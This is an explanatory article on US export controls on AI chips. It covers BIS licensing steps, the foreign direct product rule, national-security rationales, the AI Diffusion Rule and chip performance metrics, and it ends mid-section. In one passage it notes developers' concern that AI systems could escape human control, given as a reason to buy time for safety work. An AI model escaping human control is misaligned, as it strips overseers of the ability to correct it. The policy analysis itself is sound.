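# US export controls on AI chips and the AI Diffusion Rule

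## How US export controls work and how AI chips came under them

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that require companies to get a government license before they send the most powerful AI processors to certain countries, buyers or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The controls began in October 2022 and targeted China. In January 2025 BIS extended the license requirement to the whole world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the license requirement for China stayed in force throughout.

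The AI chip rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), an older and much broader set of rules covering goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EAR's current legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a transaction needs no license unless the regulations expressly require one, and BIS says only a relatively small percentage of exports require a license application. Advanced AI chips are among the items that do need a license.

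### What an AI chip does and who makes it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips run text or images through the model, calculate how far its prediction is from the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across the entire training set. When someone later uses the model, the weights stay fixed, and the chips combine them with the user's input to compute an answer piece by piece. Training and use both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do this work at the same time, while an ordinary processor does far fewer operations at once.

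A rough calculation shows why the number of chips matters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice might sustain 40 percent of that. One H100 would need about 475 years to train the model, and 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. Running the model takes only about two operations per weight for each token, but a service with millions of users still needs many chips. The chips must also keep fetching the weights from memory, and memory speed often limits them more than arithmetic speed.

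Few companies can make such a chip, and none makes it alone. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips on the world market but own no factories to make them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. TSMC depends on machines from a few suppliers: ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the most advanced lithography equipment; Tokyo Electron in Japan; and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. American firms also dominate chip design software. Server makers then install the finished processors, commonly eight to a server.

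### One shipment, step by step

Suppose a company in California sells 100 such servers, holding 800 H100s, to a data center operator in Malaysia. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine the seller's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

The seller first classifies its goods under the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code. Entry 3A090 covers AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so the servers fall under 4A090. The seller may classify the goods itself or ask BIS to do it, but it is liable if it ships without a required license, even if the cause was a classification mistake. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are designated EAR99 and can usually be exported without a license.

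Whether a chip needs an export license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups. Groups A:5 and A:6 contain allies and other partners. Group D contains countries of concern, numbered by the type of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. China is in all three. BIS (2023) applied its revised chip controls to countries in D:1, D:4 or D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Malaysia is outside those D groups, but exports there now need a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of diversion risk. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, provided the seller meets reporting requirements.

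A sale can also require a license because of who the buyer is. Sellers must check the Entity List, which names the foreign companies, institutes and people that BIS regards as a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying a listed party needs a license for the items specified in that party's entry, which for many Chinese firms means everything subject to the EAR. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities and modified 14 existing entries, all connected with advanced chip production, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed entities, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended this change from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026.

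Even if the Malaysian operator appears on no list, the seller needs a license if the operator's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in Shanghai. This applies wherever the servers will be located. The headquarters test took effect on November 17, 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). Exporters became unsure whether the test still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that the test predated that rule and was still in force.

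The seller must then consider what the operator will do with the servers. Under an end-use control, the seller needs a license if the buyer plans a use that BIS has singled out, even if the item and the country would not require one. These uses include work on a supercomputer in China and, since November 2026, renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The controls generally apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the use. In the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by choosing not to investigate. The fifth fact is what else the buyer does, which concerns support for weapons proliferation, such as financing or freight forwarding.

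If a license requirement applies, the seller looks for a license exception, a standing permission to export under stated conditions. Exceptions generally do not override the prohibitions on particular users and uses. If no exception fits, the seller can apply for a license.

Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, BIS has nine days after registering a license application to check the classification and either decide the case or refer it to other departments. Defense, Energy and State may review any application. BIS controls AI chips for reasons of regional stability, so they are among the main concerns of Defense and State. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

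If departments disagree about a license application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. The department then has five days to appeal that decision to the Export Administration Review Board, which is chaired by the Secretary of Commerce and also has 11 days. A final appeal, again within five days, goes to the President. BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but cases can take longer because BIS does not count time spent on official checks of the buyer, on waiting for assurances from a foreign government, or on delays to which the applicant agrees.

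A license review policy guides officials' decisions. In October 2023, BIS set a presumption of approval for AI chips going to most destinations outside the arms-embargoed group, and a presumption of denial for that group, for Macau, and for companies based in either. It has since relaxed the policy toward China for some chips. If BIS intends to deny a license, it must tell the applicant the legal basis and, as far as secrecy permits, the specific reasons. The applicant has 20 days to respond and can appeal a final denial within 45 days.

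An approved license covers only the items, parties and uses in the application. It is void if the applicant made a false or misleading statement to get it, and BIS may revoke it without notice. Officials can check a buyer before they decide, but they rely largely on what the applicant tells them, which makes licensing vulnerable to buyers who set out to deceive.

The obligations continue after the servers arrive. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* distinguishes exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as the sale from California to Malaysia. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as a later shipment of the same servers to Vietnam. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within the same foreign country, such as a sale of the servers to another company in Malaysia. Each can need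 its own license. Goods that pass through Malaysia on their way to China count as an export to China.

### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

The servers in the example left from California, so US jurisdiction was simple, but many real servers never enter the United States. TSMC can fabricate a chip in Taiwan, another firm can mount it in a server there, and the server can ship directly to a buyer elsewhere in Asia. The EAR ordinarily cover items inside the United States, US-origin items anywhere, and foreign-made goods in which controlled US content exceeds a set share of the value, usually 25 percent, or 10 percent for a few destinations under the tightest restrictions. A chip made in Taiwan might meet none of these tests.

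The foreign direct product rule is another basis for US jurisdiction, and it depends on how a chip was made rather than what it contains. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can come under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or if it is made in a plant that is itself a direct product of such American technology or software, or that has a major component that is. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology or software, and a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

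TSMC's production lines contain American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting the layers of a chip. A single essential machine of the right kind can bring a chip under US law, even if a Chinese company designed the chip and no American part went into it.

For AI chips, the rule also requires that the chip or computer be of a controlled type, such as one in entry 3A090, and that it be going to a place the rule covers. Until January 2025, those places were the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries outside the partner groups, and the rule also covered companies based in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever they operated. BIS then widened the condition to any location in the world, and kept that wording when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule. A chip that the rule makes subject to the EAR does not always need a license. Under the current country list, an H100 can go from Taiwan to a Japanese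 company in Tokyo without one.

The US government has no police power in Taiwan, where local law still applies. Its leverage over TSMC is commercial. The company needs American machines, spare parts, software and customers, and BIS could cut off much of that supply to a firm that defied it. Because the rule depends on this leverage, it can't control chips from a factory that uses no American technology.

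### From listed companies to a whole class of chips

BIS first used the foreign direct product rule in its modern form in May 2020, when it tied the rule to the Entity List (Federal Register, 2022). Foreign factories using American technology then needed a license to supply certain listed firms. The original target was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2022 BIS used the same method against Chinese organizations that it linked to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

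A company on a restricted list can get around it by ordering through a new firm or an unlisted intermediary. The October 2022 rule controlled the chips themselves. It created the entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them, and restricted their sale to any buyer in China. It also covered equipment for making advanced chips, to keep China from replacing the imports with its own production.

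BIS issued the October 2022 rule and most later chip rules as interim final rules, which take legal effect before BIS takes public comments. Companies objected, and one commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule and that confused firms would block lawful trade to be safe. Others wanted more consultation and longer notice. BIS simplified some provisions but defended the speed, arguing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts. Issuing rules before taking comments helps explain why BIS has had to revise them so often.

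The main steps were these:

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licenses to send advanced AI chips, and computers that contain them, to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS redraws the chip thresholds, covers more countries and adds the headquarters test.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extends the license requirement for AI chips worldwide.
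- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster recount.
- **January 2026:** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule and restricts remote access to AI chips by Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster.

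## Why advanced chips are treated as national security items

US officials have said they restrict AI chips to keep them out of particular military, intelligence and surveillance uses in China, and to keep the United States ahead of China in AI as a whole. These two goals often appear in the same document, but they lead to different policies. For example, selling chips to a Chinese online retailer does not undermine the first goal as long as the chips stay with the retailer, but it may undermine the second, because the retailer could use them to train better models. There is also no obvious point at which a general lead would be large enough.

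### Two aims in the official record

BIS justified its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), mostly by citing particular uses of advanced computing. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It added that China was using AI tools to monitor its citizens without regard for human rights. Because surveillance inside China is not a military threat to the United States, BIS treated it as a foreign policy issue and made human rights part of the grounds for refusing licenses.

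Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). It had previously followed a "sliding scale", he said, on which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He was speaking of a lead in chips rather than in AI, but he named AI among the technologies in which leadership was a national security imperative. He also said export controls could be used to harm an adversary as well as for prevention, citing that year's restrictions on Russia, which had driven it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

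When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it answered a commenter who had quoted Sullivan's speech and warned that the United States would struggle to keep such a lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS said the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described. It denied that they were protective trade measures and added that it did not want to impair civilian trade. These positions are easier to reconcile under the Export Control Reform Act. In it, Congress declared that national security requires US leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing, so keeping a lead is itself a security purpose under the act.

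In its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, BIS again focused on particular uses: weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. It exempted computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers and social media users, because they do not pose the same threat. The exemption fits that focus, since an agency seeking the largest possible lead would have reason to restrict recommender systems too, as their profits can pay for AI research.

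John Moolenaar, the chairman of a House committee on China, combined the aims when he welcomed the rule as a way to keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and to protect "America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). BIS added a commercial goal in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), saying that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes.

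### The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Some AI developers also support the controls because they worry that AI systems could escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons, and they want time to prevent this. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained the argument to ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that if the United States and China are level, neither will slow down, and opponents of American safety laws can rightly object that China would take the lead. If the United States is two years ahead, its developers can perhaps spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. The United States could also gain a lead by developing AI faster, but that would leave less time for safety work than holding China back.

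Amodei preferred this to relying on a treaty. He argued that no authority can bind the two governments the way one law can bind all the American companies. He thought negotiation was worth trying but expected little from it without much stronger evidence of danger. He also conceded that his own plan might be futile.

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei made a related argument about power. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, it and the United States would both have such systems, and China might direct more of its talent and industry toward military uses. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better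 AI. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the goal was to prevent military dominance and that China should share in the benefits to science and medicine. So he wants a general lead chiefly because he expects military power to follow from it. But chip controls cannot easily limit China's military power without also limiting those benefits, because a country without enough chips to run the best models gets the medical benefits only if someone abroad supplies them.

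Anthropic has kept to this position. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, it hoped that democracies would secure a commanding lead by that year and avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race". According to Quartz, a January 2026 essay by Amodei included chip controls among its proposals for buying time. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) then called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. At least one American developer has therefore used some of the lead for caution, though far less than six months of it. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from controls on them, so the argument deserves close examination.

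Critics reply that denying China advanced chips intensifies the race it is supposed to calm. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but asks which capabilities make up a lead, how a small advantage in a model turns into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. A commenter on the 2022 rule told BIS to expect China to be under heavy pressure to stay at the frontier by every viable path. Controls could add to that pressure by convincing Chinese leaders that Washington regards AI as decisive.

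*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between teams to build a powerful AI. In the version with two teams that know each other's strength, each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. More precaution slows a team down, and the winner's level is the probability that no disaster follows. Let Δ be the leader's head start and e the enmity between the teams, where 0 means that a team does not mind losing and 1 means that losing is as bad as disaster. Suppose the leader chooses precaution s. The follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower will therefore overtake if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e. To stay ahead, the leader can choose precaution of at most Δ/e.

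In the model, a leader with a head start of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can take precaution of 0.4. If controls increase the head start to 0.3, it can take precaution of 0.6. If they also increase enmity to 0.75, precaution falls back to 0.4, and any further enmity makes the world less safe than it would be without controls. Amodei expects the larger head start to matter more, while critics worry about the enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China. The model also omits the race among American companies, which a lead over China does not slow. Amodei relies on domestic law to slow that race.

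### General-purpose AI matters militarily

Whatever the aim, the case for controlling chips depends on four premises: general-purpose AI matters militarily, computing power limits what a developer can do, governments can control who gets the chips, and separating civilian buyers in China from military ones is impractical.

The US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026 provides evidence for the military premise. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press accounts citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software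 was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

If these reports are right, a military found a commercial language model useful enough to put into its targeting system. The reports don't show how much the model added to Maven's other software, or whether the speed produced a military advantage. The school strike is also a reminder that faster targeting is not necessarily accurate.

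The evidence from hacking is more direct. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names. Fable is for general use and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations in those fields can apply for Mythos. A government that trained a comparable model could leave the safeguards out.

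However, many weapons don't need advanced chips. A drone can recognize a vehicle with a small model that runs on the kind of processor found in a phone. A commenter told BIS that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which US controls hardly affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but answered that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to help design advanced weapons do depend on advanced chips. Sullivan's dishwasher example supports the commenter's point as much as his own, because Russia kept building weapons with the chips it could find.

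BIS's point about design is also weaker for nuclear weapons than it appears. The United States designed and tested the warheads in its present stockpile before 1992, using far slower computers. One H100 can do more than 10,000 times as many high-precision operations per second as a Cray Y-MP, a leading supercomputer of 1988. More computing power helps a country refine designs without test explosions, but chip controls cannot remove the nuclear arsenal China already has. The military premise is stronger for cyber operations and for sifting large amounts of intelligence, because those tasks use large models that run in data centers.

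### Computing power limits what a developer can do

Developers have found that models improve steadily as they spend more computing power on training. Amodei illustrates this with invented figures. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. If a new method then doubles efficiency, a developer could reach 40 percent for $5 million. Amodei argues that developers instead keep spending the $10 million, which on the same curve now gets them to about 46 percent, so better methods do not reduce the demand for chips.

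The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much time a chip advantage is worth. In early 2025 Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who knows the same methods as a rival but has a tenth of the computing power would reach the rival's current level in about 20 months, by which time the rival would have advanced further. Faster progress in methods would shorten the delay, to 12 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

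The main objection to treating advanced chips as national security items is that methods now matter more than chips. Some of the best evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 sustains 40 percent of its peak speed, 50,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation by January 2025, although some were weaker versions made for the Chinese market. A Chinese developer may therefore be able to complete a single training run of this size even under the controls.

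Better data can also substitute for chips. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Chip controls don't stop a Chinese developer from downloading better public text. But the largest models in the experiment were trained with 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and the result may not hold at that larger scale.

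Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers need chips to test which new methods work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. With those exponents, a laboratory with the same labor as a rival but a tenth of the computing power would progress about 35 percent as fast, and would need 6.6 times the labor to keep up. The exponents are uncertain, but any model of this kind implies that a shortage of chips slows the discovery of better methods.

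Some methods also work well only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that improves efficiency by 10 percent in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A developer confined to small runs might test the idea, see little benefit and drop it. Even if a competitor published the method, the developer would gain less from it in small runs.

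The need for chips continues after training. A model can often give better answers if it uses more computing power on each task. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) observes that some models now keep improving when they use more computing power per task than they did in training. Companies also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and can work in large teams. Suppose 10,000 agents each process 10 million tokens a day with a model of 100 billion weights. At two operations per weight for each token, they need 2 × 10²² operations a day, or roughly 2,300 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed. A million such agents would need roughly 230,000 H100s. A country with few chips might have an excellent model but be unable to run it on that scale.

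Limiting China's chip supply is better suited to maintaining a general lead than to denying particular uses. An intelligence agency that wants one model to search intercepted messages needs only a small share of a large country's chips, and a government can give its own agencies priority. A shortage will probably affect companies and universities before it affects the armed forces. It limits China's military mainly when a military use requires a very large number of chips or depends on a strong civilian AI industry.

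### Governments can control who gets the chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. People can copy data and share algorithms, but a chip is in one place at a time, and its owner can keep others from using it. Officials can count chips and rate their performance, and large collections of them are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Only a handful of companies can make the chips or the equipment used to produce them, so a government can regulate the supply by dealing with those companies.

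Large numbers of AI chips are much harder to hide than small ones. A million H100s would fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, weighing about 16,000 tonnes at roughly 130 kilograms each. At full load, the servers would draw about 1.25 gigawatts before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Fifty thousand H100s would need only 6,250 servers and about 63 megawatts, which is easier to spread over several ordinary data centers. Amodei accepts that the controls could never have stopped China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He argues that a buyer can hide $1 billion of trade, but not easily $10 billion or $100 billion.

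Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controlling computing power has limits. As hardware and methods improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so a dangerous model may eventually run on equipment too common to track. Some harmful systems, including specialized ones, may need little computing power from the start.

China can also build up its own industry. A commenter told BIS that the 2022 controls had already significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials. BIS replied that it had focused on "key gateway items" that China needed and did not make. That reasoning can justify a control only while China cannot make the items. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, which he considered almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to come by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects AI to change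 the military balance more slowly should give much more weight to the risk that controls help China's chip industry grow. Nvidia's main argument for selling weaker chips to China is based on the same risk.

### Civilian and military buyers are hard to separate

Before October 2022, BIS tried to identify the Chinese buyers that worked for the armed forces and refuse only those. By 2021 it had added to the Entity List 28 Chinese organizations connected with supercomputers, military modernization or similar concerns, including four that it linked in 2015 to supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. The 2022 rule covered all of China because BIS no longer thought sellers could reliably identify the end use.

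BIS's main reason was military-civil fusion, a Chinese national strategy to share technology and expertise between civilian organizations and the defense sector. BIS wrote that China spends heavily on removing the barriers between the two. If a university, a cloud company and a weapons laboratory share equipment or research, an honest seller may never learn of a prohibited use, in which case an end-use control has no effect. Sullivan later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China has no meaningful separation between the military and civilian realms, so civilian breakthroughs flow directly into national security work.

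*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Kania and Laskai, 2021) argues that American officials often treat the strategy's ambitions as accomplishments, and that China has struggled to carry much of it out. The United States also encourages its armed forces to use commercial technology, such as Claude, which has reportedly been used in Maven. But BIS's argument can hold without complete fusion, as long as a military user could get access to chips through some civilian buyers and the seller could not tell which ones. An owner can switch an H100 from training a translation model to training a military one without any physical change that an inspector could see.

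BIS's own exceptions weaken the claim that civilian and military use in China are always impossible to separate, though they don't refute the concern about military-civil fusion. When BIS exempted recommender systems from the 2026 rule, it assumed that a data center operator could tell that use from others. This is more plausible for rented chips than for chips shipped to China, because the operator keeps the hardware and can cut off the customer. The case-by-case review of certain chips for China also makes sense only if officials can learn enough about an individual buyer.

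### What earlier controls show

A strategic good here means one that adds greatly to military power and that a rival cannot easily replace. Many such goods also have civilian uses, and governments have tried to control several of them with very different results.

Enriched uranium is the most successful case of controlling a technology with both civilian and military uses. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to 5 percent takes roughly 70 percent of the separation work needed to reach weapons grade. Even so, inspectors can measure the enrichment level. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of nuclear material and uses seals, cameras and site visits to check that none has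 gone missing, and most supplier countries follow common export guidelines. These controls failed to stop Pakistan and North Korea, but they made it slower and harder to get a bomb.

AI chips lack most of these advantages. Officials cannot tell from a chip's performance whether its user is civilian or military, and no international inspectorate counts chips after delivery. BIS also introduced the 2022 chip controls unilaterally, although it said it would replace them with multilateral ones if other countries agreed. The uranium controls suggest that a control on a dual-use good can last for decades if officials can measure something closely tied to the dangerous use and keep checking after the sale.

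By contrast, the United States had relaxed most of its export restrictions on encryption software by 2000. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition and generally allowed companies to export mass-market software only with weak 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days using his research institute's computers. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, for free in 1991, and users soon copied it around the world. Supporters later printed its source code in a book, which they could lawfully export, and people abroad scanned the pages. The restrictions inconvenienced American companies without keeping strong encryption from determined foreign users.

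An H100 chip cannot be copied over the internet the way encryption software, published AI methods and downloadable models can. This is a reason to control the hardware, but hardware controls do not stop AI knowledge from spreading.

Export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s are the closest precedent. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that such controls made sense only if important military problems required these machines, countries of concern could use them for those problems, and the technology had features that made control practical. The modern argument about AI chips closely matches the first and third conditions. From 1996 the United States set separate limits for civilian and military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, requiring a license above 7,000 million theoretical operations per second for civilian buyers and above 2,000 million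 for military ones. Sellers did not always respect this distinction. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegally selling computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and was fined $8.5 million.

Ordinary progress in computing weakened the policy more than illegal sales did. Office computer processors became faster every year, and engineers learned to link many cheap machines into one powerful cluster. By 2002 the government had raised the limit for China and Russia to 190 billion operations per second, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. A performance limit for AI chips faces the same problem. BIS rates each chip individually, so a buyer cannot avoid the control by splitting a large order but can still combine many chips that each fall below the limit. Slow links between chips and limited memory make such a cluster less efficient but still usable.

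Gaming graphics cards are the hardest case for the argument, because millions of people buy them and they do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips. In 2010 the US Air Force built a supercomputer called Condor from about 1,700 PlayStation 3 consoles, which were cheap for their performance. Amodei told ChinaTalk that banning the sale of gaming consoles to China would be too large an economic burden for a targeted policy. But BIS's 2023 limits covered Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, and Nvidia then designed a slightly slower version for Chinese customers.

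Gaming cards still differ from data center chips in their memory and their links to other chips. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the usual H100, and lacks the fast direct links that let H100s work together on one large model. Gamers have little use for those links. A control aimed at features that large AI systems need and games do not can avoid most ordinary buyers, but a limit based on arithmetic speed alone will cover more gaming cards as they get faster.

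## Which chips are controlled and which may be sold to China

BIS decides whether to control an AI chip mainly by its peak arithmetic speed. It set limits in October 2022 and replaced them in October 2023, and each time Nvidia designed chips for China that were just below them. Since January 2026, the limits no longer determine which chips can be sold to China, because BIS considers license applications for some chips far above them, including Nvidia's H200.

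### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Chips handle shorter numbers faster but less precisely. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest, so a seller can't get a lower rating by quoting the speed for another bit length.

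BIS counts multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total as two operations, as chipmakers do in their brochures. Nvidia's brochures list the H100's speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, but only for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS uses the "dense" speed, which is measured without skipping any.

The other measure is performance density:

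Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the processor's circuits. BIS counts only logic dies, not memory, and only those with the three-dimensional transistors that most chipmakers adopted at around 16 nanometers. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

Limiting density as well as TPP keeps companies from evading the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a company divided the H100's design into four chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below a limit of 4,800, and a buyer could link all four to match the H100's total TPP. But each would also have a quarter of the H100's area, so its density would still be 19.4.

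The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the versions that go into eight-chip servers, except for the H800 and H20, where it uses ratings reported by the trade press. Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighboring chips, counting both directions. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads from its own memory.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
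|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 80 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 80 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 80 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 96 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 141 | 4,800 |

### October 2022: the A800 and H800

BIS first restricted these chips through private letters to certain companies. The October 2022 rule turned those recent letters into a general regulation, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022).

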